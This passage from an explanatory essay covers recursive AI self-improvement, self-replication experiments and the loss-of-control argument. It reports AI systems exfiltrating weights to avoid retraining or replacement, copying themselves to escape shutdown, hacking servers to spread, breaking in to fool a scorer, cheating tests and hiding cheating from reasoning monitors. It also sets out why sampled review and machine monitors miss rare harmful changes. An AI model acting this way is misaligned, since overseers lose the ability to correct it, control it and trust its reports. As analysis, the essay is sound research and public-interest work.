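OpenAI's figures on tasks are more informative. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist,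 Jakub Pachocki, had at the same time called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey revealed little about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also objected that the report did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation. Such acceleration could be dangerous even while a company still employed all its researchers.

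### The mathematics of the loop

Whether AI research speeds up as AI improves depends on a contest between two effects. Better AI supplies more research effort, but the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets this out using a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995:

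*progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI, roughly the amount of useful work it does with a given amount of computing, *L* is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. It is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

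If AI does the research, the effort available is the amount of computing, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting *C × A* in place of *L* gives:

*progress per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing both sides by *A* turns progress into a growth rate:

*growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)*

With a fixed amount of computing, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

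Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. After five doublings, *A* is 32 times its original value. If λ is 0.7, the growth rate has doubled (32^0.2 = 2), so the next doubling takes six months. If λ is 0.2, the growth rate has fallen to about 35% of its original value (32^−0.3 ≈ 0.35), so the next doubling takes about 2.8 years. These results depend only on the difference between λ and β. If β is 1 or more, λ would have to be above 1 for this loop to accelerate without more computing, and Jones's model rules that out.

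In the fast case, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total and the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 7.7 years. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before then, when progress reaches a limit the equation leaves out.

One such limit is the time each cycle of improvement takes, since a model must be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a cycle can never take less than a month, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it will always be finite. Even so, a system that improved enormously every month would leave people very little time to respond.

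The model also measures efficiency, not intelligence. A more efficient AI lets a company run more copies of the same researcher, whereas Good's argument was about a machine that designs a more intelligent one. There is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but because that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

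It could be hard to tell when the loop starts to reinforce itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows from epidemiology to define a reproduction number for AI research. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. In Jones's model, if λ exceeds β by only 0.01, five doublings raise the growth rate by less than 4%, which no existing measure of AI would detect. Progress can also be very fast when the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more chips.

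### Bottlenecks

A loop can also stall because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go on writing code and running experiments and 20 on deciding what to do and checking the results. If AI does the 80 hours of work ten times faster, they shrink to eight. The other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times as fast. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

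*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would go only five times as fast. To do better, the company has to automate some of the deciding and checking as well.

As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and the company responded in part by automating it. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Automating review may well speed up the work, but it also moves a task from people to AI, and whether people can still supervise the result matters to the argument about losing control.

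Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, so it is a poor guide over longer periods. If coding comes to take almost no effort, researchers will take on projects they would never have attempted. Anthropic cites more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce a type of error. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Counting it as four years saved would be wrong, because nobody would have spent that long on it.

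Computing power is another bottleneck. An agent can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but someone has to pay for the chips to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If more ideas are of little use without more experiments, a shortage of computing power will soon limit what automated researchers can test, even if they cost little. Economists' estimates of how far more ideas can make up for fewer experiments are inconclusive.

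### Whether the loop has begun

People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun mean different things by the term. According to a note from METR (2026), some writers use it whenever a model's abilities contribute to the next model, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without people. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI use their models to build new ones, so recursive self-improvement has certainly begun in the first sense, though not as Anthropic itself defines it.

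Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if researchers, computing and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

*return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of research gains on AI capability > 1*

The return to research is λ divided by β in Jones's model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because AI training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They put the final quantity, the effect of efficiency on capability, at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at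 least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

They found almost no direct evidence on that effect, so they made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At that rate, each point gained leads to a little over half a point more, so the effect shrinks with each round.

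That result could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the real gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4% per point. But they also cite an estimate that training efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That change alone would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the models became much more useful, so the latest models may contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening now but may be possible in the near future.

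The companies' figures for code output can't establish how much faster research is going. OpenAI warns that the amount of code its teams generate is easy to count but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. Staff could produce several times as much code without research going several times as fast, if much of the extra code is for less important work or has to wait for computing power. According to OpenAI's data, agents are also succeeding more often on the tasks its researchers give them, but a higher success rate on today's tasks doesn't necessarily mean faster discoveries.

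The strongest evidence of acceleration is how quickly the companies are shifting resources to AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't devote that much computing to agents unless it thought they were useful, although it could be mistaken, and the share may have started close to zero. Anthropic also points out that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, rather than every seven months as before. But computing and spending grew over the same period, so the faster doubling doesn't show that AI caused the speedup.

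A real acceleration could still be brief. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the others will eventually hold back progress. Some parts also have a limit to how much they can improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations of this kind, strongest in work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. AI might then improve very quickly at making AI more efficient but much more slowly at running a business or treating patients.

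Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In a study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029. Effective computing combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the methods that use it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, which could happen without any acceleration afterwards, because a machine might be able to replace AI researchers at the same cost and make discoveries no faster than they did.

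The companies could narrow this disagreement by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share of research spending spent on running AI agents, and few recent figures for the amount of computing used to train new models. They also suggest a randomised trial in which a company gives some researchers a newer model than others and compares their progress. This would directly measure the effect they had to estimate from a staff survey.

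## AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on other hardware without human help. It can do this without getting better at anything, so self-replication is a separate concern from the loop of self-improvement. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, under which a working copy must be running and able to respond to instructions, keep going when someone switches off the original, and have all the original's functions, including the ability to make further copies.

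An agent that uses a closed model over the internet can't meet this standard by copying only its own program. The copy would still send every request to the developer's servers, and the developer could stop it there.

### Files, worms and escaped weights

If an engineer asks a coding agent to back up its own model's weights, the agent copies a file that does nothing by itself. Someone still has to load the weights onto suitable chips, start the software that runs them and connect the agent's program. In a replication experiment, the AI system has to do all of this itself.

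A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another over a network, and most worms contain no AI model. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents had conflicting goals for the same piece of software. The agents deployed worms against one another, and these worms copied themselves but not the Claude model.

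The distinction blurs when a worm uses a language model to plan its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that the researchers built and kept on an isolated network. It runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over and works out a different attack for each new target. The attacker pays nothing for each new infection because the worm uses stolen computing power, and no AI company can stop it by refusing its requests. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, the researchers came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow.

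In exfiltration, a model sends its own weights out of the developer's systems. The model could stop there, leaving the weights on an outside server until somebody ran them. An open-weight model can replicate without exfiltrating anything, because its weights are already public.

Some people also apply the term "self-replication" to a chatbot's personality. In *persona self replication experiment*, a persona that had emerged in GPT-4o used retraining tools and help from a stronger model to direct its own reproduction on an ordinary GPT-4o and, less faithfully, on a Llama model. This is not self-replication in the usual sense, because the persona did not copy any weights, but deleting every copy of a particular set of weights would not remove such a persona.

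Making a copy is also much easier than keeping it running. A copy on a rented server disappears when nobody pays the bill. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives that name to AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and treats them as a near-term possibility. Such a system would have to keep earning or stealing money, move when a host shut it down, and change its behaviour when defenders learned to recognise it. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether a system can make copies, and have done little to test whether the copies would last.

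### What a copy needs

To keep running, a copy needs the model's weights, hardware that can run them, money for that hardware or stolen access to it, and some way to persist when people try to remove it. How hard these are to get depends on the model.

A small open-weight model can easily obtain its own weights and the hardware to run them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1–2 an hour. But a small model is less capable than a larger one, so it is more likely to fail at breaking into a machine, earning money or repairing a faulty installation.

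A large closed model may be good at all of those things, but its weights are on servers that the developer guards. To copy itself, it would have to get the weights out and then find specialised hardware to run them on. Air and colleagues point out that it might avoid some of these obstacles by training a smaller model to imitate it, or by installing a different model. The smaller model would be less capable, and either one might not pursue the same goals as the original.

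### The Fudan experiments

In 2024, OpenAI and Google tested their models on some of the component tasks of self-replication and reported a low risk. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole task in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, using two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They gave each model a command line and a program for planning its steps, and told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". Neither model refused, and Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

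In three of its trials, Llama failed to work out how to do the task. For example, it did not account for a copy needing its own running model. In response to a suspected technical conflict, one system shut down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt.

The title claims more than the experiment can support. Each system had its own files in its working folder, had full use of the machine and was following an instruction. In the counted trials, the copy also appeared on the same device, although Pan and colleagues report that earlier runs between two networked machines had worked. The models showed that they could install and start a complicated piece of software, which human administrators do routinely. With only ten trials, five successes are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%.

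In the same study, a system escaped shutdown by copying itself. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to make the copy first. This shows that a malicious person could make a system harder to switch off, but it isn't evidence of whether the model would resist shutdown without such code.

The 2025 study covered 32 systems, again with ten trials each, and 11 systems copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. The smaller model can run on a personal computer. The researchers again gave the systems access to the target, which this time was a simulated machine on the same physical server.

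Pan and colleagues also describe systems that copied themselves without an explicit instruction. While working on an unrelated task, one system came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and replicated so that it could continue. This result is more relevant to what a system might do unasked, but the researchers built the scenario to look for this behaviour, so the result can't show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use.

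### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four areas of self-replication: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying a copy onto computing hardware, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, where the score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

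If a model succeeds 7% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A real agent might get ten attempts at writing a script, but perhaps only one at entering a guarded server before someone notices.

RepliBench also never required a model to do the tasks in sequence. If a model had an independent 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, it would succeed in all four only about 13% of the time.

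The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the Institute's view that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources, which a copy needs in order to run.

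### Breaking in first

The Fudan researchers had given their systems access to the target. In a May 2026 study for the non-profit Palisade Research, Air and colleagues required the agent to break into a server before copying anything to it. Each server had one weakness of a common type. A run counted as a success if the copy on the new server responded to requests.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
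|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |

Claude could already break into these easy targets in May 2025. Over the next nine months it improved at transferring the weights and getting the copy to run, which is ordinary engineering work. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about how close a model is to replicating from its general skill with software. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the figures for Claude are probably out of date.

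However, only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude's 81% is the rate at which it installed a copy of Qwen, because nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights.

The percentages also leave out runs in which the model refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times and succeeded 12 times, which is 33% of the runs it attempted but 15% of all runs. The larger Qwen model refused often but inconsistently, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

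Some copies made copies of their own. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt, and the researchers then stopped it. It was a single successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In the laboratory, the larger Qwen model managed the second step 9% of the time and the third 6%, on targets with different weaknesses.

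Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers were much easier to attack than real ones. The servers had no monitoring or other defences, and the agent knew the name of its target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find a vulnerable server with the right chips, and the researchers think this is probably the main bottleneck. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought an intruder moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very conspicuous.

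Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people run AI models. Both points seem right, but for different places. The traffic would probably stand out on an office network, but it might not in a data centre full of AI chips, which is where a copy of this size could run. The attacker also has a time advantage, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite.

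### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could spread on cheap household devices instead of in data centres. They ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes.

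A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set itself up to run on eight of nine types of hardware. The work was slow, taking 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. When the smaller model passed notes from one generation to the next, its set-up success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Later copies could thus benefit from earlier failures without any change to the model's weights.

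Zhou and Freeman then tested the whole cycle on eight simulated Android devices that could be accessed without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the cycle without GLM-5.2's help.

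The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 spread a different model. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Their study is more useful for showing how far models that fit on cheap devices are from completing the cycle, which none of them can do at present. The researchers roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

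Even a very large fleet of such devices would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines, most of them Android television boxes. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most about 40 high-end AI chips. That would be far too little to train a frontier model, but the copies would be scattered across homes in many countries and could not be switched off from one central point.

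### When a population grows

Whether copies spread depends on how quickly people remove them as well as on how quickly they multiply. Suppose each copy rents its own server and spends its profits on new copies. Then:

*daily growth rate = (earnings − running cost) / set-up cost − removal rate*

In an illustrative example, each copy earns $30 a day, spends $20 on its server and needs $100 to set up another copy. Its daily profit of $10 pays for a tenth of a new copy, so without removals the population grows by 10% a day. If hosting companies remove 12% of the copies daily, the population shrinks by 2% a day, and 1,000 copies fall to about 545 in a month. If the companies remove only 5%, the population grows by 5% a day, doubling in about 14 days, and 1,000 copies become more than 4,300 in a month.

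The model is equally capable in both cases. A more capable model could change the result. If each copy earned $35 a day, the population would grow by 3% a day even with 12% removed daily. Hosting companies can also slow growth by making copies more expensive to set up. If identity checks raised the setup cost from $100 to $250 per copy, growth before removals would fall to 4% a day, and removing 5% a day would be enough to shrink the population.

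Past botnets give some idea of realistic removal rates. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that when internet providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. At a steady pace, those figures correspond to removing about 17% and 9% of the remaining infections a day. In the example, the higher rate would shrink the population by about 7% a day, while the lower one would let it grow slightly. Mirai was ordinary malware, though, and an AI system that could work out how to return to a cleaned device might be harder to remove.

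If hosting companies needed ten days to find half the copies, they would remove only about 7% a day, and the number of copies would still grow by about 3% a day.

The formula assumes that money limits growth. A copy running on stolen hardware, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, has no rent to pay and doesn't need to earn anything. Growth then depends on how quickly each copy can break into another machine and set itself up there, and it slows as vulnerable machines run out. Owners can reduce the number of vulnerable machines by securing their devices, even if no one has found a copy yet.

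### Ability and inclination

Replication tests measure how well a system can copy itself when asked, not whether it would try to do so unasked. In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence that models were attempting to replicate spontaneously, even though their scores on these tests had risen steeply.

Under particular experimental conditions, AI models have tried to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Another 2024 study found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a new model would replace them. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), over half of the models tried to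 replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

These results show that the inclination depends heavily on the situation. They also suggest that a system doesn't need a lasting wish to survive in order to copy itself. It might do so because more copies would help it finish a task, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in to fool a scorer. Training that only discourages models from valuing their own survival would not prevent this kind of copying.

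A model's tendency to copy itself without being told to matters much less when a person wants the copies to spread. A criminal can train away any tendency to refuse in an open-weight model and then instruct it to replicate, so the remaining obstacles are the model's ability and the defences it meets. A closed model copying itself without instructions would need both the tendency to do so and a way to get its weights past its developer's security and run them elsewhere.

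## The argument that humans will lose control, and the replies to it

The incidents described so far did limited damage, and people regained control each time. The argument that humans will lose control of AI permanently has five premises:

1. AI systems will be able to act against the people supervising them, with serious effect.
2. Training does not ensure that AI systems pursue what their developers intend.
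3. People will not notice or correct the resulting failures in time.
4. People cannot undo some of those failures.
5. Developers will not stop before such a failure happens.

If all five premises are true, some AI system will eventually escape human control permanently. If any of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, though other problems may remain. If AI systems were too weak to do serious harm, they would only be a nuisance when they misbehaved. Powerful systems that reliably did what their developers intended could still serve a dictator, and people could still come to depend on them too heavily to stop using them. If people caught every failure in time, misalignment would be an expensive maintenance problem. If they could undo every failure, they could learn from accidents, as airlines have. And if developers stopped early enough, the other four premises could all be true without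 anyone coming to harm.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest recent case for this argument in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, but he spoke only for himself in the lectures.

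In Christiano and Wiblin's published version of the lectures, an AI takeover means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition is much narrower than the EU's definition of loss of control and close to the permanent kind of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report.

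Christiano thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He doesn't expect them to go that fast, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

In his account, training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. AI then takes over AI research, and before long there could be billions of agents that are faster than people and better than the best humans at almost everything. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two main steps, because the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Much of the disagreement is about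 how likely those two steps are.

### Whether AI systems could act against supervision

The Hugging Face attack leaves little doubt that AI agents can do damage through computer networks. Christiano also points to how fast they are improving. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%.

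BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years, though he accepts that it can't continue at this pace forever. He thinks more powerful systems could mount cyberattacks, manipulate people, create new weapons and take over robots and other infrastructure. The evidence for cyberattacks is good, but using passwords that people have left exposed on the internet is very far from defeating an army, and the evidence for the other abilities is much thinner.

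The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether very capable AI systems will also become powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. By this definition, a very capable system has little power if people give it only narrow access to data, money and machines. They think people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, mostly doubt this and try to make sure that powerful systems have good goals.

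Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations have to redesign their work around it. Factories took decades to do this with electricity. Narayanan still held this view in July 2026, when he told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the main effects would take decades.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, objects that gradual effects don't show that people can control AI as they controlled earlier tools. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so no bank or hospital had to adopt them before they could do harm. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic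 precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, doubts that today's language models can reach human-level intelligence. He argues that learning to predict text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan in it. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. This suggests that the limits on reasoning, at least, are further off than arguments like LeCun's imply. But a computer can't check a plan for running a city the way it can check a proof, so LeCun could still be right about action in the world even if he is wrong about mathematics.

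Even if LeCun is right, his objection applies only to one way of building AI. He is working on another, and if it succeeded, people would have to find a way to control those systems too.

### Whether training produces what developers intend

A developer can reward only what it can measure. Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests. The agent can earn the reward by writing good code or by altering the tests, and training encourages both equally unless someone notices the difference.

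Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that the problem is more fundamental than cheating on tests. An agent that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can be confident of succeeding, and complete control would mean stopping people from interfering. Cohen also describes possible solutions, such as training systems to imitate people, to be pessimistic about the results of their actions, or to care only about the near future, but these all seem to make a system less capable.

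Cohen's argument applies to a system that aims at reward. Training by reward might instead produce a system with useful habits that happened to earn rewards, much as a child brought up with praise may grow into an adult who doesn't live for it. Developers can't yet tell which kind of system they have made.

Christiano thinks the existing remedies are promising but partial, and he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He says that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he says that the human-feedback method he helped to invent is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point". His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on an alternative, which he thinks has a chance of success nearer to 10% than 50%.

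*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. For each study, three of the researchers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then combined the ratings into a judgement for each property.

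| Property | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several independent demonstrations, but in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (earning rewards in unintended ways) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and goals that misfire in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
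| Autonomous replication | Speculative | The two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found evidence against it |

"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. It means there is some evidence for the property, but the studies have serious weaknesses. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues point out that the studies they chose probably over-represent striking positive results, which gives the low grades more weight.

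They say, however, that their findings don't refute the theory. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. Researchers also can't responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence might stay weak even if the danger were real.

This is a reasonable defence, but if people use it to explain away every weak result, no experiment could count against the theory. The theory does make one prediction that researchers can check, which is that deception and reward hacking should become more common or more effective as models improve, unless developers find remedies. Uuk and colleagues report that several of the properties are already increasing. The attack on Hugging Face came too late for their review. It happened on real servers, so nobody can dismiss it as a product of an artificial setting.

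Kapoor and Narayanan don't dispute that models will sometimes misbehave. They argue that developers would probably do more good by spending an extra dollar on controlling agents than on alignment, because companies are neglecting control techniques that already exist. Their optimism therefore depends on people catching failures and limiting the damage.

### Whether people will notice and correct failures in time

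Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the leading AI companies are moving towards less human supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI. People would read the results of the AI agents' experiments, review their reports, and try to check that the agents were still on task. Piper argues that there would be too many agents for people to monitor, so people would have to rely on AI to tell them what was happening.

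Piper's title goes further than the companies' statements. The companies have announced plans to automate research, and Piper infers the loss of supervision from those plans. The plans may also take longer than the companies hope. In an August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But agents could overwhelm the people checking their work without being able to do open-ended research.

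Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents that each submit one code change an hour, and a reviewer can check four changes an hour. Checking every change would require 7,500 reviewers on duty at all times. Because the agents work day and night and a person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the company would have to employ about 31,500 reviewers. No company would automate its research if doing so required more reviewers than agents.

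The company could check a random sample instead. A hundred reviewers on duty could read 400 changes an hour, or one in 75. If 1% of changes contained the same fault, about four would turn up in each hour's sample, and the reviewers would probably notice the pattern that day. But a single disastrous change would have a 74 in 75 chance of going unread. Sampling is therefore much better at catching common faults than rare ones, and the most serious failures may be rare.

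A machine reviewer could read all 30,000 changes. If ten changes an hour were harmful and it caught 95% of them, it would still miss one every two hours. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless changes, it would raise about 300 false alarms an hour, enough to keep 75 human reviewers busy. A second machine reviewer that also caught 95% would cut the misses to one every 40 hours, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same harmful changes.

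A 95% success rate is also optimistic, given that Anthropic's reviewer caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Even perfect checks of individual changes wouldn't show whether the research as a whole would lead to results the company would regret.

Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This would have given OpenAI early warning of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI has reported that when it trained a model not to write about cheating, the model sometimes stopped writing about it and kept cheating.

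In lecture slides from 2025, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a dilemma. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, models may learn to conceal bad intentions. If they reward only the answers, the reasoning may drift into a dialect that people can't follow. Some researchers are also experimenting with models that don't reason in readable language, because they might perform better.

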